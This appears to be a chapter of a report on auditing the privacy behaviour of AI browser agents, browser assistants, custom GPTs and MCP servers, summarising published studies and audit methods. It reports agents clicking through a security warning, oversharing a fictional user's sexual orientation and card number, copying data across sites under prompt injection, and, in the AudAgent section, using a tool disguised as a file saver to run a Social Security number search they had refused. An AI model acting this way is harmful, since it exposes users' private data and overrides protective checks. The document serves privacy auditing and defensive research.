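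### Eight browser agents compared with ordinary browsers

Browser agents can do far more on a page than search agents, so a honeysite can test more of their behaviour. Ukani and colleagues took 15 measurements of each of eight agents, using honeysites, existing browser test pages and the providers' documentation. They recorded 30 privacy concerns and found at least two in every agent.

The researchers counted a concern only if a person using the agent's underlying browser directly would not have faced it. They compared agents built on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, with Chrome itself. This rule avoids blaming agents for problems that ordinary web users also have. For example, most of the agents blocked no more trackers than Chrome does, so the researchers recorded no concern. These agents would have compared less favourably with Firefox or Brave, which have built-in tracker blocking.

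| Area | Concerns |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's components | 8 |
| Protection against insecure and malicious sites | 8 |
| Tracking across sites | 3 |
| Consent banners and permission requests | 5 |
| Personal information given to sites | 6 |

The total of 30 concerns depends on what the researchers chose to count. They counted seven because an agent works only with a model on someone else's servers, which is part of how those products are designed. Others are more like faults. For example, six of the eight agents opened a test page from Google's list of dangerous sites without the warning Chrome would have shown. Browser Use did show a warning about an untrusted security certificate, but the Claude model controlling it clicked through to finish the task.

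Some of these results were soon out of date. Perplexity had fixed the missing warning in its Comet browser by 2 December 2025, less than six weeks after the researchers reported it. OpenAI dismissed a report of the same problem in ChatGPT Agent.

### Three versions of a consent banner

The consent test used the same cookie banner in three conditions. In the first, the banner left the page readable, and in the second, it covered the content. In the third, the page contained only the banner and a request to accept or reject cookies, and the price did not load until the visitor chose one. Accepting and rejecting each took one click.

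| Agent | Page readable | Content covered | Choice required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Computer Use | Rejected | Closed banner | Accepted |
| Claude for Chrome | Ignored | Rejected | Rejected |
| ChatGPT Agent | Bypassed | Closed banner | Accepted |
| Comet | Blocked banner | Blocked banner | Blocked banner |
| Nova Act | Ignored | Accepted | Accepted |
| Project Mariner | Told user it would accept | Told user it would accept | Told user it would accept |
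| Director | Closed banner | Bypassed | Rejected |
| Browser Use with Chrome | Ignored | Bypassed | Accepted |
| Browser Use with Chromium | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

A test with only the first banner would have missed most of the acceptances. Claude Computer Use rejected cookies when it could have ignored the banner, then accepted them when it had to choose, although rejecting them would have revealed the price just as quickly. Browser Use with Chromium accepted cookies every time because it came with an extension that accepts them to dismiss banners, so its results don't show what the model would have chosen.

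Comparing agents with an ordinary browser is less useful for cookie consent, because Chrome leaves the choice to the user, and many users accept too. The test shows which agents accept cookies without asking, but not whether they accept more often than their users would. That would require a human comparison group.

### Giving personal details to a shop

Ukani and colleagues then tested whether agents would give a shop their user's details. They invented a user called Sarah and supplied her email address, postcode and password through routes such as an earlier chat message, a connected Gmail account or the browser's saved data. One version of the dress-shoe page showed the price and offered a discount in return for a detail. Another withheld the price until the visitor entered something. The price came from the researchers' server, so an agent couldn't find it by reading the page's code.

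The researchers ran a control with no personal details and chose an unusual postcode, so they could tell a real disclosure from a guess. Most agents either entered made-up values such as test@example.com or reported that they couldn't get the price.

Claude Computer Use and Director passed on Sarah's email address, postcode, login details, age, gender, sexual orientation and race, even when the page already showed the price. Director also gave her credit card number. Claude for Chrome gave only her age and postcode, and only when the page did not show the price.

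In all three cases, the details came from an earlier chat message. The agents might have treated that message as permission to use the details, but a shoe shop had no need for Sarah's sexual orientation. The result doesn't show that these agents would search a user's email for the same facts. In another test, Claude for Chrome had access to the Gmail account and disclosed nothing from it.

### Carrying information from one site to another

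A researcher with several domains can also test whether an agent moves information between sites. A browser's same-origin policy normally stops a page on one site from reading content on another, even when one page is embedded in the other, so an advertisement embedded in a bank's page can't read the account balance. An agent that reads the whole screen may not have the same restriction.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. Their test pages named animals that a fictional person, Alice, liked. They put these pages in embedded frames and separate tabs, asked each agent for a summary, and checked which animals it mentioned.

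ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet all read embedded pages from other sites. The other agents didn't read embedded pages, even ones from the same site. Only Edge's Copilot read tabs from different sites without the user adding them. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that the screen showed as dots.

This access becomes dangerous when combined with prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text on a web page for an instruction from its user. A malicious page could tell the agent to copy text from an embedded page into a form. Roesner and Kohlbrenner got Atlas in agent mode to copy text from the embedded page to the outer one and the reverse. In their basic injection test, however, the user's prompt told the agent to follow the page's instructions, which makes the attack much easier. Gemini, Claude for Chrome and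 Comet refused to follow the page's instructions in the same test. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack.

A refusal is weaker evidence of safety than a lack of access, because a cleverer instruction might succeed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner therefore describe what each agent did rather than what it could do. They could be more definite about Firefox because it displays the text it sends to the model, and that text left out the embedded page.

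Memory can also carry information between sites. Near the end of the tests, Comet answered a question about Alice by naming seven animals from earlier chats and pages. A detail from one honeysite could therefore turn up in a test of the next, which is another reason to clear an agent's memory between runs.

### From test pages to live shops

A honeysite shows what an agent does under conditions the researcher chose, but not how often users encounter those conditions. ChatGPT Agent accepted cookies only when the page withheld its content. If it always behaves this way, the share of sites where it accepts cookies will be about the same as the share of sites it visits that withhold content. The honeysite result would be the same whether that share is 2% or 30%, so an auditor needs data from live sites to estimate it.

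Agents may also treat a new domain differently from an established one. Anthropic's service had begun refetching Chen and colleagues' "no-store" pages for every question. But when they asked about a public US government page also marked "no-store", it mostly answered from a copy more than ten days old.

A small change in the situation can affect what an agent discloses. Comet gave none of Sarah's details to the shoe shop, but Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* reports that in September 2025, Comet copied a user's conversation history into the search box of another company's site. Brave has an interest in such findings because it makes a competing browser with its own agent. Still, the two results don't contradict each other, because the shoe shop test involved a form that requested personal details, while Brave's involved a search box that the agent could fill with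 anything.

Researchers who test agents on live sites don't control the page or its server log, and they may also struggle to start every run from the same point. For *WebSP-Eval*, Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues tested agents on privacy and security settings at 28 live websites and had to build a browser extension to reset the accounts between runs.

*SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unnecessary personal information agents reveal on Amazon and eBay. Its 180 shopping tasks mixed useful facts with irrelevant ones. In one, a user who wants glucose test strips also mentions being divorced. The agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box, or by clicking a filter or product meant for divorced people. Two open-source agent frameworks, Browser Use and AutoGen, each attempted every task with three OpenAI models, for 1,080 runs in total.

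Every combination revealed irrelevant information. On Amazon, Browser Use with GPT-4o did so explicitly 905 times through clicks and other navigation and 182 times through typing. Roh and colleagues conclude that agents reveal about five times as much through behaviour as through text, but their other counts don't support a general ratio. On eBay, the same setup made 28 explicit disclosures through behaviour and 58 through typing. On Amazon, including facts that an observer could infer raises the totals to 950 for behaviour and 507 for typing, a ratio of less than two to one. The counts do show that clicks can reveal personal facts, and an audit that searches only typed text would miss these disclosures.

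The counts also depend on judgements that a website couldn't make. A language model labelled each action after seeing the user's full prompt, the list of irrelevant facts and the agent's next goal, whereas Amazon would see only the action. Some of the supposedly irrelevant facts were arguably useful, such as a preference for Bluetooth, and a shopper might be glad that the agent had filtered for it. A click on that filter reveals much less to a shop than a search for "recently divorced women", but each counts as one disclosure.

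In a small test with 13 of the invented users, instructing the agent to avoid irrelevant information raised the disclosure rate from 58.9% to 86.0%. Removing the irrelevant facts from the prompt worked better, since the agent no longer had them to reveal. It also raised the task completion rate by up to 17.9 percentage points, although Browser Use's model judged its own success. The rate fell slightly in one group of eBay tasks.

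## Inferring what providers collect and share on their own servers

A provider can pass a user's conversation to an advertising company from its own servers, over a connection that outsiders cannot record. Traffic captured on the user's device doesn't show where data goes after it reaches the provider, and a honeysite's log covers only the agent's visits to that site. Auditors can still plant a piece of information with the provider and look for its effects in messages to a planted address, in the advertisements or prices an account receives, and in the agent's later answers.

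### Seeded identifiers that resurface

A seeded identifier is most useful when only one organisation receives it. Suppose an auditor opens an agent account with a new email address, then has the agent buy shoes with the same address. If a mattress company later emails that address, either the provider or the shoe shop could have passed it on. Giving the shop a different address removes the ambiguity. The auditor should also create a few addresses and never use them, because mail to those would point to a leak at the mailbox company or to a spammer guessing names.

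Auditors can plant other values, such as a unique web address in a private document that the agent reads. A request for that address weeks later, from an unfamiliar network, would show that a person or program had found the link, though it might only be the provider's security scanner. Public web pages are a poor place to plant them because some services reuse fetched pages across accounts.

Even a message sent to an address that nobody could guess doesn't show how the sender got the address. If a company uses addresses only to match profiles, the evidence is more likely to appear in advertising than in messages.

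### Earlier uses of advertising as evidence

Many websites auction advertising space while the page loads. An ad exchange runs the auction, and advertisers bid to show the visitor an ad. A bidder has to match its own cookie with the exchange's before it can recognise the visitor.

*Tracing Information Flows Between Ad Exchanges Using Retargeted Ads* (Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, 2016) used retargeted ads, which show a product the person has already viewed, to find out which companies exchanged data. If a simulated shopper views a lamp on a page where only company A has a tracker, and an ad for that lamp later arrives through company B, information about the visit has probably passed from A to B. The researchers recorded the chain of requests behind each ad to check whether the two companies had matched cookies in the browser. If the companies hadn't, the exchange probably took place between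 servers. The researchers distinguished four kinds of sharing in 35,448 ad impressions, including cases that a search for cookie matching would have missed.

Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, applied a similar idea to Amazon's Echo speakers, whose traffic they couldn't decrypt. They gave each of nine speakers its own Amazon account and an interest, such as fashion or pets. To create each interest, they installed the 50 most-reviewed voice apps in its category and played the apps' sample commands aloud. A tenth speaker, the control, had no apps.

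A browser logged in to each account then visited 200 websites that use header bidding, a form of auction that reveals the bids to the browser. The researchers crawled the sites 6 times after installing the apps and 25 times after using them with spoken commands. Installation alone made no discernible difference to the bids. After the commands, the median bids for the nine interest accounts were 1.9 to 5.2 times the control's, and six of the nine differences were statistically significant.

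The study's best-known figure, bids up to 30 times higher, compares the health and fitness account's highest bids with the control's average. Overall, the health and fitness account's bids were not significantly higher. The control speaker was also idle, so the study can't separate the effect of a particular interest from the effect of using the speaker at all. With only one account per interest, a quirk of the control account could have affected all nine comparisons, although the lack of a difference before the commands makes this less likely.

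The ads were harder to interpret than the bids. A dehumidifier ad appeared seven times, all for the health and fitness account, which had used an air-quality app. But a Kindle ad appeared 14 times, all for the religion account, and had no apparent connection to the apps that account had used. Seeing an ad in only one account is therefore weak evidence of targeting.

Some of the best evidence came from Amazon. When the researchers requested the data Amazon held on the accounts, the file for the fashion account listed fashion and beauty among its advertising interests. After they released a preprint, Amazon updated its Alexa pages to state that it uses interactions with the speaker to target ads. This confirmed that Amazon used the data itself. The evidence that Amazon shared the data is weaker. Advertisers that matched cookies with Amazon bid more on average than other advertisers on most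 of the interest accounts, but they also bid about three times as much on average as the others on the control account.

### Advertising tests on agents

Ads in AI products make this kind of test possible on agents, but an ad that fits the current conversation isn't evidence of a stored profile. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Microsoft uses the whole conversation in a session to trigger ads in Copilot, and OpenAI selects ChatGPT ads mainly for their relevance to the conversation. An auditor should therefore use one conversation to reveal an interest, then look for related ads on other companies' websites or in a later conversation about a neutral topic.

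In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) measured ads that MCP servers insert into the results they return to agents. They contacted 101,363 open servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 579 of them, including 226 that returned ads in response to test queries.

To find out what the ads depended on, the researchers chose 171 tools that returned ads and asked each about two topics. They phrased each topic with two intents, usually a bare search and a request to buy, and repeated every query in five rounds, 15 minutes apart. They measured the overlap between two sets of ads as the number of ads in both, divided by the number in either. Identical queries gave an average overlap of 0.938. Changing the topic lowered the overlap by 0.42, and changing only the intent lowered it by 0.40.

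The researchers needed the repeated queries to tell how much of the change was random. The averages also combine tools that behaved very differently, since the topic had no effect on the ads from 45% of them, while 29% replaced their ads almost entirely. The results show that many servers use the current query to choose ads. Pouryousef and colleagues leave open whether the servers also use other details from the conversation or forward them to third parties.

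An auditor can test prices in much the same way, by requesting the price of the same item from two accounts at the same time. Prices also change with stock, location and a shop's own experiments, so a single price difference shows very little.

### Testing what nine browser assistants remembered

An agent's later answers can reveal whether its provider has kept information about the user. Vekaria and colleagues combined this test with traffic analysis in their study of AI browser assistants. The published version covers nine: Monica, Sider, ChatGPT for Google, Merlin, MaxAI, Perplexity, Harpa, TinaMind and Copilot. The preprint also included Wiseone.

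For the traffic analysis, the researchers opened 20 websites, half of them behind a login, and asked each assistant to summarise a page and answer a question about it. Merlin sent its own servers the contents of web forms, including a Social Security number typed into a tax-refund page. Harpa and MaxAI sent data to Mixpanel, an analytics company. Perplexity's server fetched each page itself without the user's login, so it didn't receive the private version.

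To test for profiling, the researchers invented a rich man from Southern California, born in 1989, who liked equestrian sports. They chose an unusual interest so that an assistant would be unlikely to suggest it by chance. Each assistant went through four scenarios:

| Scenario | How the researchers revealed the five traits |
| --- | --- |
| Control | They didn't reveal them before asking the test questions |
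| Search | They typed statements about the man into Google or the assistant |
| Browse | They visited ten pages, two for each trait, without using the assistant |
| Summarise | They visited the same pages and asked for a summary of each |

In the search scenario, for example, the researchers mentioned living in Beverly Hills and then required a yes or no answer to "Do I live in Southern California?" At the end, they asked about all five traits together and requested three holiday activities, counting the answer as personalised if at least one involved horses. They repeated these final prompts in a new tab. They ran each experiment three times and reported the majority answer.

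Vekaria and colleagues report that only Monica and Sider used all five traits in both the original tab and a new one. Harpa personalised its answers only in the original tab, and Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong evidence of profiling.

The preprint's control results make the findings for Monica and Sider less clear. Both assistants answered yes to the questions about age and equestrian sports, and suggested a horse-related activity, even when the researchers had revealed nothing. Vekaria and colleagues suggest that the assistants may have treated the questions themselves as information about the user, which is plausible because asking "Do I like equestrian sports?" hints at the answer.

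The evidence is therefore stronger for location, gender and wealth, because both assistants answered no to these questions in the control scenario and yes after the searches. After browsing alone, their answers to all five questions were the same as in the control, so there is no sign that they built a profile from the pages visited. MaxAI is more likely to have done so, because it answered no to every question in the control scenario but yes to age and interest after browsing, including in a new tab.

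With only three runs, some positives could also be due to chance. If an assistant with no stored information answers yes 20% of the time, the probability of at least two yeses in three runs is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. If all nine assistants behaved this way, about 14 of their 135 answers across the search, browse and summarise scenarios would be false positives.

### Persistence within and across sessions

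The model may answer correctly in the same tab without a profile, because the earlier statement can still be part of the conversation it reads. The answer is better evidence about storage the further the auditor moves from the original conversation.

| Where the assistant recalls the trait | What it supports |
| --- | --- |
| Same conversation | The earlier text was still available to the model |
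| New tab, same browser session | Something outside that conversation stored the trait, on the device or a server |
| Clean browser on another device, same account | The provider's servers stored it |
| Same test after the user deletes the history | The provider kept some of the information after deletion |

The new-tab test covered only the second row. Traffic analysis gave some evidence about longer storage. Harpa and Copilot kept the full chat history in a browser database that survives closing the browser, and sent it to their servers with each new query. Yet Harpa did not reveal the traits in the new-tab test, so an assistant can have access to information without using it in an answer.

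Recall across sessions can also come from an ordinary memory feature. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that the system made 95.36% of them without a direct command from the user. An auditor should record the memory settings and repeat the test with memory turned off. In either case, a recalled trait shows that the provider kept and used the information, but not whether the provider shared it with anyone else.

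### A test with 40 accounts

Ads shown outside the provider's own products can give some evidence that the provider shares user data. Suppose an auditor creates 40 accounts with an agent, each with its own email address, browser profile and network address. In 20 accounts, chosen at random, the auditor tells the agent that the user has taken up beekeeping. In the other 20, the auditor mentions baking, so that both groups are equally active. The auditor otherwise gives the agent the same tasks in every account.

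Before and after the disclosure, each account's browser visits the same news websites and records whether any beekeeping ad appears. Here is an invented result:

| Accounts that saw a beekeeping ad | Beekeeping group | Baking group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the disclosure | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| After the disclosure | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The baking group provides a baseline, since some beekeeping ads will appear anyway. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, notes that ads matching a user's interest can appear regardless of the user's profile. Using several accounts in each group also shows how much the ads vary between accounts set up identically. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), another TikTok audit, created two accounts for every combination of settings to measure this variation.

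The auditor should count accounts rather than ads, because one account may see the same ad 30 times. If the disclosure had no effect, Fisher's exact test gives about a 3% chance of a gap of at least 9 to 2 in either direction. The estimated increase is 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 57. A 6 to 2 result would be much less convincing, because a gap that large would occur by chance about 24% of the time.

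The 9-to-2 result supports the claim that telling the agent about beekeeping changed the ads the accounts saw, but the provider's servers are only one possible route by which that information could have affected the ads.

| Other explanation | How to check it |
| --- | --- |
| The agent searched for beekeeping supplies, and a shop's trackers recorded the visit | Make the disclosure in a chat that involves no browsing |
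| Trackers on the provider's chat page received the conversation's title or text | Block third-party requests on that page for half of each group |
| The provider chose the ads through its own advertising business, without giving the data to advertisers | Identify which company selected each ad, and use sites where the provider sells no ads |
| Advertisers treated accounts on one network as a household | Use separate network addresses |

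The second explanation is serious because many chatbot pages exposed conversation details to trackers in Jazlan and colleagues' tests. If the difference disappears when the browser blocks those requests, a visible leak is the likelier cause. If it remains, sharing between servers becomes more plausible, though each combination of disclosure and blocking would have only ten accounts. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the provider had passed on the sentence about bees, a label such as "gardening", or an email address on a list of likely customers.

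The separate email addresses provide a second test. If a beekeeping catalogue arrives at one of them, that is evidence that the provider shared data, but only if the auditor has not used the address anywhere else, including to log in to the news sites.

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

Suppose sharing raises an account's chance of seeing a beekeeping ad from 10% to 30%. A test with 40 accounts, 20 in each group, would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Finding one 80% of the time would take roughly 70 accounts in each group. If 2 of the 20 accounts in each group saw the ad, the 95% confidence interval would still include an increase of up to about 21 percentage points.

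A larger sample wouldn't help if the shared data had no effect on the ads. There might be no beekeeping campaign that month, or the recipient might use the data for something other than advertising. An advertising company might also recognise the accounts as automated and ignore them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) warns that test accounts following fixed rules can behave too predictably to represent real people, and proposes having AI agents run them instead.

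The Echo study includes a case where Amazon had profiled a user but the ads didn't reveal it. After Iqbal and colleagues installed the apps but before they used them, the bids showed no discernible targeting, yet Amazon's file on the health and fitness account already listed two advertising interests: electronics, and home improvement and tools.

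## Checking behaviour against privacy policies and store rules

Once auditors know where an agent's data goes, they can check whether the provider told users about it. Researchers call this a test of flow-to-policy consistency, where a flow is one type of data reaching one recipient. They developed the method on mobile apps, and it also works for other published commitments, such as a provider's statement about robots.txt or an app store's list of prohibited data.

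### Putting the policy and the traffic in the same form

The auditor first saves a dated copy of the policy, because providers revise their policies. The auditor then breaks the text into statements of who collects or receives which data, for what purpose, and whether the provider affirms or denies it. *LADFA* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to extract such statements. Finally, the auditor puts each flow in the traffic log into the same form, with the owner of the receiving domain as the recipient.

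Policies usually use broader terms than a traffic log, so the auditor also needs a list of the specific terms that each broad term covers. For example, "contact details" includes email addresses, and "third parties" includes analytics companies.

Suppose an auditor signs up for a shopping agent with a seeded email address, and the address later appears in a request to Tallyworks, a fictional analytics company. The only relevant sentence in the agent's policy is "We share contact details with service providers to run our service."

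| | Observed flow | Policy statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Email address | Contact details |
| Recipient | Tallyworks, an analytics company | Service providers |
| Purpose | Not visible in the request | To run the service |

The policy covers the flow only in general terms, so the label is "vague". A user who read it could not have learned that an analytics company would receive the address. Different wording would change the label:

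| Relevant wording in the policy | Label |
| --- | --- |
| "We share your email address with Tallyworks" | Clear |
| "We share contact details with service providers" | Vague |
| "We collect your email address to manage your account" | Omitted |
| "We do not share your email address with anyone" | Contradictory |

The "omitted" example is easy to mislabel because the policy does mention email addresses. However, it covers only the provider's own collection of them, not their transfer to another company.

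Even the "vague" label depends on judging Tallyworks to be a service provider. If its terms let it use the addresses for its own products, the description fits badly and "omitted" may be fairer. The auditor should record such judgements so that others can check them.

Purpose is harder to compare because a request rarely reveals why a company wants the data. Bui and colleagues (2021) included purposes in their analysis of about 23,100 Android apps and found inconsistencies between traffic and policy in 69.66% of them.

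### The precedent from mobile apps

These labels come from PoliCheck, a tool that Andow, Mahmud and colleagues used on 13,796 Android apps in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2020). They ran the apps, recorded 45,603 flows of personal data and compared each flow with that app's privacy policy.

PoliCheck divides contradictory cases into two groups. A disclosure is "incorrect" if the policy denies a data flow that occurs. The game Furby Boom sent a device identifier to Unity, a game-software company, although its policy ruled out sending device identifiers to any third party. A disclosure is "ambiguous" if the policy both affirms and denies the flow. The policy of another game, Flip Diving, said that advertising companies would collect users' data but also that the developer didn't give data to third parties for marketing.

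If a policy says the provider shares "contact details" but "not your email address", a reader would take the second phrase as an exception to the first. PoliCheck would therefore label a transfer of the email address as incorrect rather than ambiguous. Contradictions within policies are fairly common, and *PolicyLint* (2019) found them in 14.2% of 11,430 app policies.

Up to 42.4% of the apps in the PoliCheck study had at least one data flow that the policy omitted or described incorrectly, and 5.2% collected or shared a type of data that their policies said they did not. A comparison that looked only at data types and ignored who received the data would have wrongly passed up to 38.4% of apps, mostly by treating a statement about the developer's own collection as permission to send data to advertisers. Even when developers disclosed sharing, they were often vague. For 40.4% of flows to third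 parties, the policy used only the broad term "third party".

Jazlan and colleagues similarly compared the privacy policies of 20 chatbot websites with the traffic they had recorded from those sites. All 20 policies listed purposes such as analytics or advertising, but eight named none of the third parties in the traffic. The policies of ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but left out Microsoft Clarity, which received conversation text from all three. A partial list can mislead more than a general description, because readers may assume it is complete. Under PoliCheck's rules, the Clarity flows would count as vague if the policy also mentioned a broad category such as analytics providers, and as omitted if it did not.

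### Finding the policy that applies

Several policies can apply to one agent, because its controlling software, its model and each of its tools may come from different organisations. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) note in *AUDAGENT* that model companies' general policies usually govern agents, while some popular agent frameworks have no policy of their own. The auditor therefore has to match each data flow to the organisation responsible for it before checking it against a policy.

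The policy may also be missing. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) checked the policy links for 109 outside services used by custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users build and share. It found that 92 links led to an accessible policy. Most of the others were broken or led to the service's home page, and one was still a placeholder.

### OpenAI's GPT store in 2024

Custom GPTs were an early large-scale test of these methods on language-model products. A GPT can connect to outside services through "Actions". For each Action, the developer publishes a specification that lists and describes the data fields ChatGPT may send, and links to a privacy policy.

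For *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025) collected 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions in May 2024. Only 4.6% of the GPTs used an Action. The researchers used a language model to sort the field descriptions into 145 types of data, pick out the policy sentences about data collection, and compare each data type with each of those sentences.

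When sentences led to different labels, the researchers kept the most favourable one. A policy that clearly disclosed a flow in one sentence and denied it in another would therefore count as clear, whereas PoliCheck would label it ambiguous.

Most types of data had no matching disclosure. Wu and colleagues report in their abstract that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed their data collection, but their detailed results show that this figure also includes vague disclosures. Show Me, one of the Actions they list as consistent, collected ten types of data and disclosed all ten only vaguely.

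Checking the store's rules was simpler because one list of prohibitions applied to every developer. OpenAI banned the collection of passwords and API keys (codes that give software access to an account). Among the GPTs with Actions, 9.1% (about 0.4% of all GPTs in the study) had an Action that requested some kind of security credential. API keys were the most common, requested by 6.1% of GPTs with Actions, while 0.7% requested passwords.

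These results describe what developers declared, and a declared field may never carry any data. Some developers had apparently left OpenAI's sample Actions in their GPTs by accident, including one for a fictional pet shop. The researchers did not record live traffic, but they chatted with a few GPTs to see what the Actions requested. In one case, a recipe GPT passed the user's whole query, including health details, to an advertising Action.

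### Why 37.9% of GPTs had broken traceability

*Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,286 GPTs with Actions, using listings from around April 2024. It reports that over 37% of GPTs had "broken traceability" between the data they sent and their privacy policies.

| Traceability | GPTs | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
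| Complete | 792 (15.0%) | The policy mentions every type of personal data in the declared fields |
| Partial | 2,258 (42.7%) | The policy mentions only some types, or uses general terms |
| Broken | 2,004 (37.9%) | The policy is missing, unusable or mentions none of the types |
| Not analysed | 232 (4.4%) | The policy is not in English |

Most of the GPTs labelled "broken" probably had no usable policy, rather than one that didn't match their behaviour. The researchers had policy text to compare for 3,400 GPTs. Another 1,650 or so had none, not counting the 232 with policies in other languages. If all 1,650 counted as broken, only about 350 of the broken GPTs had a readable policy that failed to mention the data.

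Of the 792 GPTs in the "complete" group, 753 had no fields for personal data and therefore nothing to disclose. Only the other 39 asked for personal data and disclosed all of it.

The difference between the 15% here and the 5.8% in the earlier study doesn't show an improvement, because the studies measured disclosure differently. Carrillo and colleagues counted GPTs and treated general wording as partial disclosure, while Wu and colleagues counted Actions and accepted vague wording.

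Carrillo and colleagues also ran a small live check. They copied three Actions from the store, pointed them at their own servers and chatted with the GPTs. A weather Action received only the location the user had typed. An Action with a field for the original text received the whole prompt, even though the field's description included an instruction for ChatGPT to mask names. An Action for writing CVs received every requested detail that appeared in the prompt.

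The test shows that ChatGPT fills in declared fields, at least in these three cases. It also shows that a list of fields is a poor guide to how much personal data an Action receives, because a single free-text field can carry anything the user types. In the full dataset, 1,831 GPTs had a field that could capture the conversation, and only 0.5% of them acknowledged this in their policies.

### Checking an agent while it runs

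The GPT studies compared policies with declared fields. AudAgent, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in November 2025, compares policies with an agent's actual messages as it works. Four language models first read the policy and list the types of data it covers, along with the conditions for collecting, using, sharing and storing each one. AudAgent then keeps only the data types that at least three of the models listed.

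While the agent runs, AudAgent captures its exchanges with the model and outside tools. A program on the user's device searches them for personal data and records where each item came from, whether the task used it and which tool received it. AudAgent then checks each item against the policy and can warn the user or block the message.

In one demonstration, the researchers asked an agent running on Claude to find contact details for a man named Bob. Anthropic's policy allowed the agent to process the details, but the researchers had added a user rule against giving personal email addresses to outside tools. AudAgent flagged the agent's attempt to send Bob's email address to a search tool, which broke the user rule but not Anthropic's policy.

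The researchers also asked four agents to look up a US Social Security number online, and all four refused. When they disguised the search tool as one for saving files, the agents running on Claude and Gemini used it without a warning. The DeepSeek agent asked for confirmation, and the GPT-4o agent still refused. None of the four companies' policies specifically protected Social Security numbers, so an audit based only on the policies could have missed the problem. AudAgent has a built-in rule that blocks transfers of these numbers.

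The main evaluation measured AudAgent's parts separately, and detecting personal data was a weak point:

| Test set (100 texts each) | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts involving personal data | 86% | 75% |
| Benchmark for personal-data detectors | 64% | 52% |

The detector missed between a quarter and a half of the personal data in these tests, so a run without warnings is weak evidence of compliance. The delay was only 0.12 to 0.51 seconds per task for the three agents that completed the timing test.

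AudAgent has other limits. It checks purpose only by whether the data was relevant to the task. It measures retention by how long an item keeps reappearing in the agent's messages, which doesn't show how long a company stores it. It also needs the agent's controlling software to run on the user's device, so it can't monitor a product that runs entirely in the cloud.

More recent work also checks data before the agent sends it. The tool in *AgentPrivArena* (2026) keeps a running list of the information an agent has read, then allows an outgoing message, makes its details more general, or blocks it.

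### Privacy leaks in the code of MCP servers

When an MCP server is open source, an auditor can look for leaks without running it. In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the code of 10,655 servers and flagged 1,317 (12.4%) as at risk of leaking private data.

Many of these risks come from how MCP works. Suppose a tool fails and its error message includes an API key. The server returns the message to the agent, which adds it to the text the model reads. If the model runs remotely, the key leaves the user's machine. Searching the server's code for outgoing network requests would miss this leak, because the agent sends the key to the model, not the server.

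The researchers' tool first finds values that may be private, such as stored passwords or variables named "email". It removes lookalikes, for example a variable called "tokens_used" that only counts units of text. It then follows each remaining value through the program, a method called taint analysis, to see whether it can reach a log, an outgoing request or the result the server returns.

The tool also flags private data written to a log on the user's own machine, so the 12.4% is not the share of servers that send personal data to another company. Some flagged behaviour may also be intended, such as an address-book tool returning an email address to the model.

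Manual review can also shrink the total. In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) searched 15,452 MCP servers for several kinds of unsafe data flow, mainly security flaws. Their tool found 30 of 32 known cases in a benchmark. In the full collection it flagged 424 servers, but reviewers confirmed problems in only 87. The reviewers were looking for flaws they could report to developers, so some of the other flagged servers may still have real problems. This result doesn't give an error rate for Yan and colleagues' tool, but it is a good reason to treat 1,317 as a count of candidates.

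| | Code analysis | Live observation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Thousands of servers, including code that rarely runs | Only what the chosen tasks trigger |
| Evidence | The data could reach a destination | The data did reach it in that run |
| Likely mistake | Reporting a flow that never happens | Missing a flow that needs a particular error or setting |

Andow and colleagues chose live observation for PoliCheck because they would rather miss some data flows than report false ones. Some advertising software, for instance, collects location only if the developer has turned that on remotely, and the app's code wouldn't show whether the developer had done so.

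The two methods work well together. An auditor who finds the faulty error message in the code can install the server with a fake API key, trigger the error and search the agent's next request to the model for the key. If the key is there, the auditor has observed the leak, but still doesn't know how often users trigger it.

### When a language model misreads the policy

Reading thousands of policies by hand is impractical, and language models can help. Cui, Trimananda and colleagues (2022) report in *PoliGraph* that a language model captured more of what policies contain than their earlier grammar-based method did. But the models' mistakes can change an audit's result.

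Wu and colleagues had two people check the model's labels for 625 data items from 113 Actions. Accuracy was 87.44%. For finding inconsistencies, precision was 86.57% and recall 98.77%. These figures look good, but together they imply roughly the following counts:

| | Model flagged it | Model passed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inconsistent with the policy | 468 | 6 |
| Consistent with the policy | 73 | 78 |

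The model caught nearly every real inconsistency, but it also flagged almost half of the items that the policy did disclose. In one case, it did not recognise that "sex" in a policy covered a gender field.

These errors affect the 5.8% figure because an Action counted as consistent only if the model passed every item. If errors were independent, an Action that properly disclosed five items would pass only about 4% of the time. Errors probably cluster within a policy, which would raise that chance, but the true share of consistent Actions is still likely higher than 5.8%. An auditor can correct a rate for such errors only if the human check measured them.

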